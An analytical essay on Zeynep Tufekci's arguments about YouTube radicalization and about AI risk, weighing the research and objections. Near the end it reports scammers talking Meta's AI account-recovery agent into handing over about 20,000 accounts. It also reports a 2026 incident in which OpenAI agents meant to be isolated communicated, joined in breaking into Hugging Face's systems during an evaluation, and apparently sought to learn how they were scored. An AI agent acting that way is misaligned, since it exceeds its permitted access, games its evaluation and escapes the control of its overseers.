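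Chen and colleagues also defined "rabbit hole" so that they could count cases. A viewer had to follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, that video had to come from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video did, and the viewer could not already subscribe to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01 percent of video visits and to 3 percent of participants. For extremist channels alone, it happened to 1 percent of participants.

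These were real people with their own viewing histories, so Tufekci's objection to Ledwich and Zaitsev largely does not apply to this study. The results also count against her claim about ordinary viewers, at least for 2020. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, because the extension did not work on phones and heavy consumers of fringe videos are hard to recruit. One percent of YouTube's audience would still be a great many people, although following one such recommendation is a much smaller step than changing one's politics.

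### Automated accounts

Because real viewers choose what they watch, it is hard to isolate the effect of the recommendation software. Researchers solve this by using automated accounts, whose viewing they control. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which describes itself as the first experiment of this kind to account for personalization, tested YouTube, Reddit and Gab. Only YouTube promoted extreme content after an account had engaged with far-right material. This supports Tufekci's claim, but only for accounts that had already shown an interest.

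In a later, much larger test, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) reported that YouTube directed users, especially those on the right, to "increasingly radical content". Their preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, took its title from Tufekci's essay. In the published version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful increase in extremity.

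The team trained 100,000 accounts by having each one watch 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos of one leaning. Each account then followed YouTube's next recommendation up to 20 times. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the politicians and pundits followed by people who had tweeted it. As the accounts followed recommendations, the average video score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. The accounts in between did not become more extreme.

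Another result from the same experiment fits Tufekci's claim better. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic grew as accounts followed the trail of recommendations. The share never passed 2.5 percent, but about 32 percent of all accounts received at least one such recommendation, as did up to 40 percent of the very-right accounts. However, the list included socialists and religious conservatives as well as white nationalists and QAnon, so a recommendation from a "problematic" channel often did not expose an account to extremism.

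Accounts that follow every recommendation don't behave like people, so Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave automated accounts the histories of real users. According to the 2023 preprint, more than 150 Google accounts watched the same videos as a particular person, for half as long. Some accounts then kept copying that person, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the two groups estimates how much the person's own choices contributed. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author who had also led the study of comments, told Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than usual.

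This is the best answer so far to the demand for personalized data. But it concerns averages, and a recommender that steers most viewers toward moderate videos could still lead a few to more extreme ones.

Some reviews of the field favour the sceptics, but Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. That count combines very different findings, however. One of the seven studies found that a user could get from a video made to counter extremism to an extremist one in two clicks, which doesn't show that many people do so.

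### Beliefs and watch time

None of these studies measured whether YouTube changed anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a site made to resemble YouTube. In experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they varied how slanted the recommendations were and found small effects on political attitudes.

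"Short-term" in the title matters because, in Tufekci's restaurant analogy, customers' tastes change over many meals. The experiments make it unlikely that an evening of slanted recommendations changes many people's views on policy. They provide little evidence about the effects of watching white nationalists for a year, and no ethical experiment could assign people to do that.

Her claim about watch time is even harder to test, because only YouTube can change what its software optimizes for and compare the results. The company's engineers have written that the software optimizes for satisfaction as well as engagement. Indirect evidence is mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues found that by 2018 Alt-right channels were getting nearly one comment for every five views, so some viewers were intensely interested in their videos. But Chen and colleagues found that exposure to alternative or extremist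 channels did not increase during longer sessions.

### YouTube's 2019 changes

In January 2019, ten months after Tufekci's essay, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" had fallen by half. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked this against people's behaviour. If the figure is right, recommendations had been generating about twice as much watch time for this material, which supports part of what Tufekci said. The figure doesn't show that the viewers were unwilling or that the videos changed them.

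The changes also mean that researchers can no longer examine the system she wrote about. They recorded personalized recommendations on a large scale only after 2019. The earlier evidence consists of comments, view counts and browsing records, which don't include the recommendations people ignored, and Chaslot's data, which were not personalized.

Smith argues that anyone who still believes the 2018 claim must dismiss all the earlier studies as badly designed and also credit YouTube's changes for the later results. He wrongly places Ledwich and Zaitsev's study before the changes, though Ledwich said their data described the algorithm of late 2019. He also mentions that Hosseinmardi's browsing records include data from after the changes, but most of them come from before. Correcting the dates helps his case on balance, because the browsing records are much better evidence than Ledwich and Zaitsev's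 logged-out recommendations, and they show no drift towards extremes in the years Tufekci was writing about.

Past radicalization would also now look like demand. Someone whom YouTube led to the far right in 2016 would probably have been a subscriber by 2020, and Chen and colleagues would have counted that person's viewing as a choice. Their questions about sexism and race date only from late 2018, so YouTube could already have influenced the answers.

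The research is strong enough to reject the broad version of Tufekci's claim, that YouTube routinely turns ordinary viewers into extremists, for the years since 2019. The evidence for 2016 to 2018 leans the same way but is much thinner. Only YouTube could have kept a record of what it recommended then, and it did not reply when Quartz asked whether it would publish how often it recommends each video.

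## Her argument about AI risk, and the objections to it, 2022 to 2026

Tufekci began writing about generative AI within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (2022), she called it a significant advance, able to write about as well as a good high school student. She argued that school essays have little value in themselves, and that teachers assign them to teach students to research a subject and judge claims. Some of ChatGPT's answers were plausible but completely wrong, and only a reader who already knew the subject would notice. She suggested that students use it for research and write in class with a teacher's help. She feared that schools would instead expand surveillance, as they had during the pandemic, when software tracked students' eyes during tests.

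Tufekci had made most of her later argument by 2022, but her emphasis on jobs has since changed. That year she expected AI to "soon transform many occupations". Berkman Klein Center's *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (2022) quotes a closing passage in which she asked for policies to protect people whose skills "have been superseded". By June 2026, according to King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), she considered fears of mass unemployment largely misplaced.

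### DeepSeek and containment

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, despite US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run it. Tufekci responded in a *New York Times* column, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025). She wrote that the American approach to AI safety under both presidents was "largely nonsense" because nobody could have contained the technology.

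She contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb by restricting enriched uranium and watching a few scientists, and a state has to build each bomb out of steel and fissile material. But some AI models fit on a USB stick, and anyone who has one can copy it endlessly. She thought AI companies had sold politicians the idea of containment to hold back their competitors. She wanted the government to harden computer networks against attack and to think about how corporations and states could use existing AI to entrench their power, which had been her main fear about AI since 2017.

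The USB stick example shows why a government can't recall a model once its developer has published it, but not that a rival can easily build the next one. Tufekci says that huge data sets and powerful chips made modern AI possible, which is why American policy restricts chips. DeepSeek also spent more than the widely quoted $5.5 million. Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* that this figure left out the company's cluster of Nvidia chips, its engineers, its data and the further training that produced the final model. Tufekci accepted that the true cost might be higher and that DeepSeek might have used forbidden chips, but she answered that DeepSeek and others could keep doing whatever it had done.

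In the column, Tufekci wrote that nuclear controls "had a clear effect". But in a lecture at MIT on February 24, 2025, she cited the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that guarding a technology fails, according to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025). The record fits partial success better than either claim. Eighty years after the first bomb, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others could have built them but haven't. Controls that delayed dangerous AI by a year or two wouldn't contain it, but they would allow time for the hardening she wants. She didn't try to answer the harder question of whether the delay is worth the profits it would bring the leading companies.

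At MIT she also doubted that regulation would work in the long run. By 2026, according to the Fulbright Commission's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), she was urging governments to require guardrails and complaining of "digital pollution" that companies don't have to clean up. The two positions are compatible if the first is about who may possess AI and the second is about what companies do with it. She criticised Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, for reducing a public problem to individual consent, much as she had criticised the plans for Toronto's waterfront.

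### Artificial good-enough intelligence

AI companies often treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, as the turning point. In the DeepSeek column, Tufekci wrote that the world had already reached "the other AGI turning point", artificial good-enough intelligence, which is fast, cheap and useful for many purposes. She told the MIT audience that cars beat horses because they were easier to get, not because they were faster. Her research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, develops the example on its website. Ten thousand cars let their few owners travel faster, while ten million sit in traffic and hundreds of millions change the climate. Nobody could have learned about these effects by racing one car against one horse, and she thinks tests of a single model's intelligence have the same weakness.

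She gave the fullest version of her argument on December 2, 2025, to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Her abstract for the talk, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, explains that many institutions depend on something being difficult, and that when a technology makes that thing easy, it destroys the "mechanisms of proof, filtering, sorting and signaling" that relied on the difficulty.

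Her usual example is the cover letter. Suppose 50 people apply for a job and 40 of them really want it. A tailored letter takes an evening to write, and people with only a mild interest rarely bother, so the employer can treat one as a sign of interest even if its contents are dull. Once a language model can write such a letter in seconds, the same 40 people apply along with 460 who apply for everything, and all 500 letters are equally polished. The share of applicants who really want the job has fallen from 80 percent to 8, and the employer can't identify them from their letters. The employer starts screening applications with software, which applicants try to get past with software of their own.

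The model only had to write as well as an ordinary applicant, with almost no effort from the person using it. The reasoning resembles the economist Michael Spence's 1973 account of job-market signals, in which a signal works only if it is easier to send for people who have the quality an employer wants. Someone who wants the job will spend an evening on a letter more readily than someone who doesn't. Once the letter takes no effort, employers can't use it to tell these applicants apart.

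The employer now needs another signal. It might favour famous universities or applicants recommended by its own staff, which would hurt good candidates with neither advantage. Or it might watch people work, which worries Tufekci more. Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, reports that she told a conference of radiologists that some schools now make students write essays on camera. If AI made video, images and testimony untrustworthy everywhere, she said, the result could be "extreme, centralized surveillance". Her nightmare was "less Terminator and more Big Brother". In her 2026 Fulbright lecture in London, she added that people might need iris scans to prove they are human, and that a few companies would then hold billions of these scans.

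The account of lost signals is the best part of her work on AI. It identifies a mechanism and also covers the lab's other examples, such as a scammer who clones a grandchild's voice or a defendant whose alibi is a video. Her step from there to mass surveillance is more speculative. Schools were tracking students' eyes before ChatGPT existed, and institutions have milder options, such as interviews or the supervised classroom writing she recommended in 2022. She has also mentioned ways to verify photos and videos without sacrificing privacy, but Elon University's *Zeynep Tufekci encourages Elon students to ask 'tough questions' about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that she considers the technology barely developed.

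Tufekci's own example from history gives another reason for doubt. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to produce more Latin Bibles and indulgences, but the press helped bring about the Reformation. Yin, who attended the keynote, wrote in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* that Tufekci listed a common error, assuming that those already in power will control a new technology. If that is an error, governments and companies may also be wrong to expect AI to strengthen them.

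### Plausibility engines

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting Nazi propaganda. In *Musk's Chatbot Started Spouting Nazi Propaganda. That's Not the Scariest Part*, Tufekci (2025) described language models as "plausibility engines", not "truth seekers" or "reasoning machines". She wrote that they process huge data sets and produce whatever output seems most plausible, but that the results can be "tremendously useful", especially to an expert.

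Two essays argue against this kind of description, but both respond to other writers and neither names Tufekci. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper replies to Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic*, who had written that language models make statistical guesses about the next word and do not think. Piper answers that predicting the next word is only the first stage of training. Developers next train a model to follow instructions, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers they prefer, including accurate ones. When Piper asked GPT-2, an old model that had been through only the first stage, who was president in 1880, it continued her sentence with invented history. While she was writing the essay, Anthropic's Claude installed GPT-2 on her computer and fixed a crash in a video game it was modifying for her.

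One of Piper's readers objected that a fully trained model still produces its text by predicting the next word. That is true, but it doesn't limit what the model can do. A program that always gave the highest probability to the best chess move would play excellent chess. A model's predictions depend on its training, and training that rewards correct answers makes them more probable. Tufekci knew about this kind of training, since she had named reinforcement learning as part of AI in a 2024 interview with Joshua Brown of the University of Vermont, but her columns on plausibility don't mention it.

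In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk argues that if a chatbot does in seconds what used to take skilled people weeks, it will change the world regardless of how it works. Tufekci would agree that chatbots will change the world. She told students at Elon University in March 2026 that millions of people talking to machines that sound human was "one of the biggest historic deals ever in human history". So she is not a denialist in Mounk's sense, and his objection applies only to her claim that the models don't reason.

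### Jobs and work that software can check

That claim matters most in her column of June 30, 2026, *The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes at length in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*. She argued that because language models "can only assess which answers are probable", they are unreliable at most jobs, except coding and other work whose output an automated process can check. She wrote that surgeons, teachers and customer service staff do a different kind of work.

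Her main example was Meta, which used AI to help Instagram users recover their accounts. Scammers talked it into handing over more than 20,000 of them, including the Obama White House's. Meta disputed the cause. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its 'AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* quotes the company's notice, which blamed a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted account recovery system". A spokesman said that other internal checks had failed and the AI agent was not at fault, though Meta has an obvious interest in saying so. People fall for such tricks too. In July 2020 hackers deceived Twitter employees by phone and took over several accounts, including Barack Obama's. They targeted about 130 accounts, so the contrast with Instagram's 20,000 illustrates her older point about scale better than her new one about reasoning.

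Her other two examples are old and are weak evidence about the models of 2026. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a refund in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and McDonald's ended its trial of automated drive-through orders in 2024.

AI has since proved important mathematical theorems, but these proofs don't refute the column, because software can check a proof. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of a Millennium Prize problem in quantum physics. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of outside experts had accepted it. The proofs do count against her explanation, because the AI still has to find a proof before software can check it, and it is hard to see how a system that can't reason would find an argument that mathematicians had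 failed to find for decades.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of her forecast, because it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. Four months after Tufekci's column, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and the next best models in its table about 21 percent. Such a fast rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what these systems can do. Still, the best model fails on most of the projects, and someone has to check each result to find the failures. Clients can also inspect freelance work before using it, whereas a surgeon's mistake harms the patient immediately.

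*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) supports Tufekci's distinction itself, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Narayanan is the computer scientist who had shared her objection to the logged-out YouTube study. The gap can widen even while AI improves at both kinds of task, so the finding supports her view of which jobs will be harder for AI more than her suggestion that those jobs will go on needing people.

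Her two main arguments are also in tension. According to the theory of good-enough intelligence, people adopt a technology because it is cheap and adequate, even if it is worse than what it replaces. Meta did this with customer service. In her June column, though, she argues that AI won't take most jobs because it makes mistakes. One way to reconcile the two arguments is to ask how much an error harms whoever relies on the work. A bad cover letter does its sender almost no harm, while a bad surgeon does a hospital a great deal. Customer service falls in between, and a company may well accept more angry customers for a smaller payroll.

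### Catastrophic risk and control

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk think advanced AI could cause mass death or permanently escape human control. In the DeepSeek column, Tufekci called thinking about an attack by a future rogue AI "fantasizing". Her lab grants that many risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", but it sees a more urgent challenge in companies bringing social media's business model to chatbots. A company that depends on advertising has a reason to build a chatbot that flatters people and keeps them talking, and it could sell the chatbot's persuasive power to "the highest bidder or strongest government".

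An obvious objection, though not one taken from a published reply to Tufekci, is that harm from today's AI doesn't make harm from later AI any less likely. A society can suffer from faked voices now and lose control of a stronger system in ten years, and the first problem may make the second harder to handle. Her best reply comes from her work on attention, since talk of extinction may take attention away from voice scams and broken hiring systems. The lab's home page, *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, makes this complaint but doesn't measure the effect. Governments also prepare for dangers on different time scales, such as next winter's flu and the next century's sea level.

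Some of her other arguments concern where the fear of AI comes from. She mocks President Biden for worrying about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, whose view is close to hers, trace the whole debate to 1990s science fiction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). But an idea that comes from fiction can still be true. Likewise, OpenAI's financial interest in frightening people is a good reason to check its claims, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

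Tufekci told Brown, "I'm not making predictions", because what happens depends on what people choose. But when she calls one danger far-fetched and another urgent, she is predicting which is more likely. The dangers she takes seriously are also large. In the NeurIPS abstract, she claims that the religious wars after the printing press killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics together. This is doubtful outside the worst-hit parts of Germany, because the Second World War killed a larger share of the world's population. Printing was also only one cause of the religious wars. Still, the claim shows that she is concerned about mass death, as are those who fear superintelligence, though she disagrees with them about what would cause it.

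She also shares one of the main premises of researchers who fear a loss of control over AI. In the June 2026 column she wrote, "We can't fully control generative models", and added that developers can only nudge them and can never be sure the nudges will work. In her examples, strangers talk models into doing something foolish. The researchers worry about systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for, but the same ignorance of how models work makes both problems hard to prevent.

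An incident of this second kind occurred the following month, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that many agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The incident fits badly with Tufekci's remark in her London lecture, a few weeks earlier, that AI is "a useful toaster", although the agents were not trying to destroy humanity and the incident does not prove that such an attempt is coming.

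Her advice to harden networks looks better since the break-in. Her case against containment has little bearing on the break-in, because it depends on how easily people can copy a published model. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which could have restricted them but failed to.
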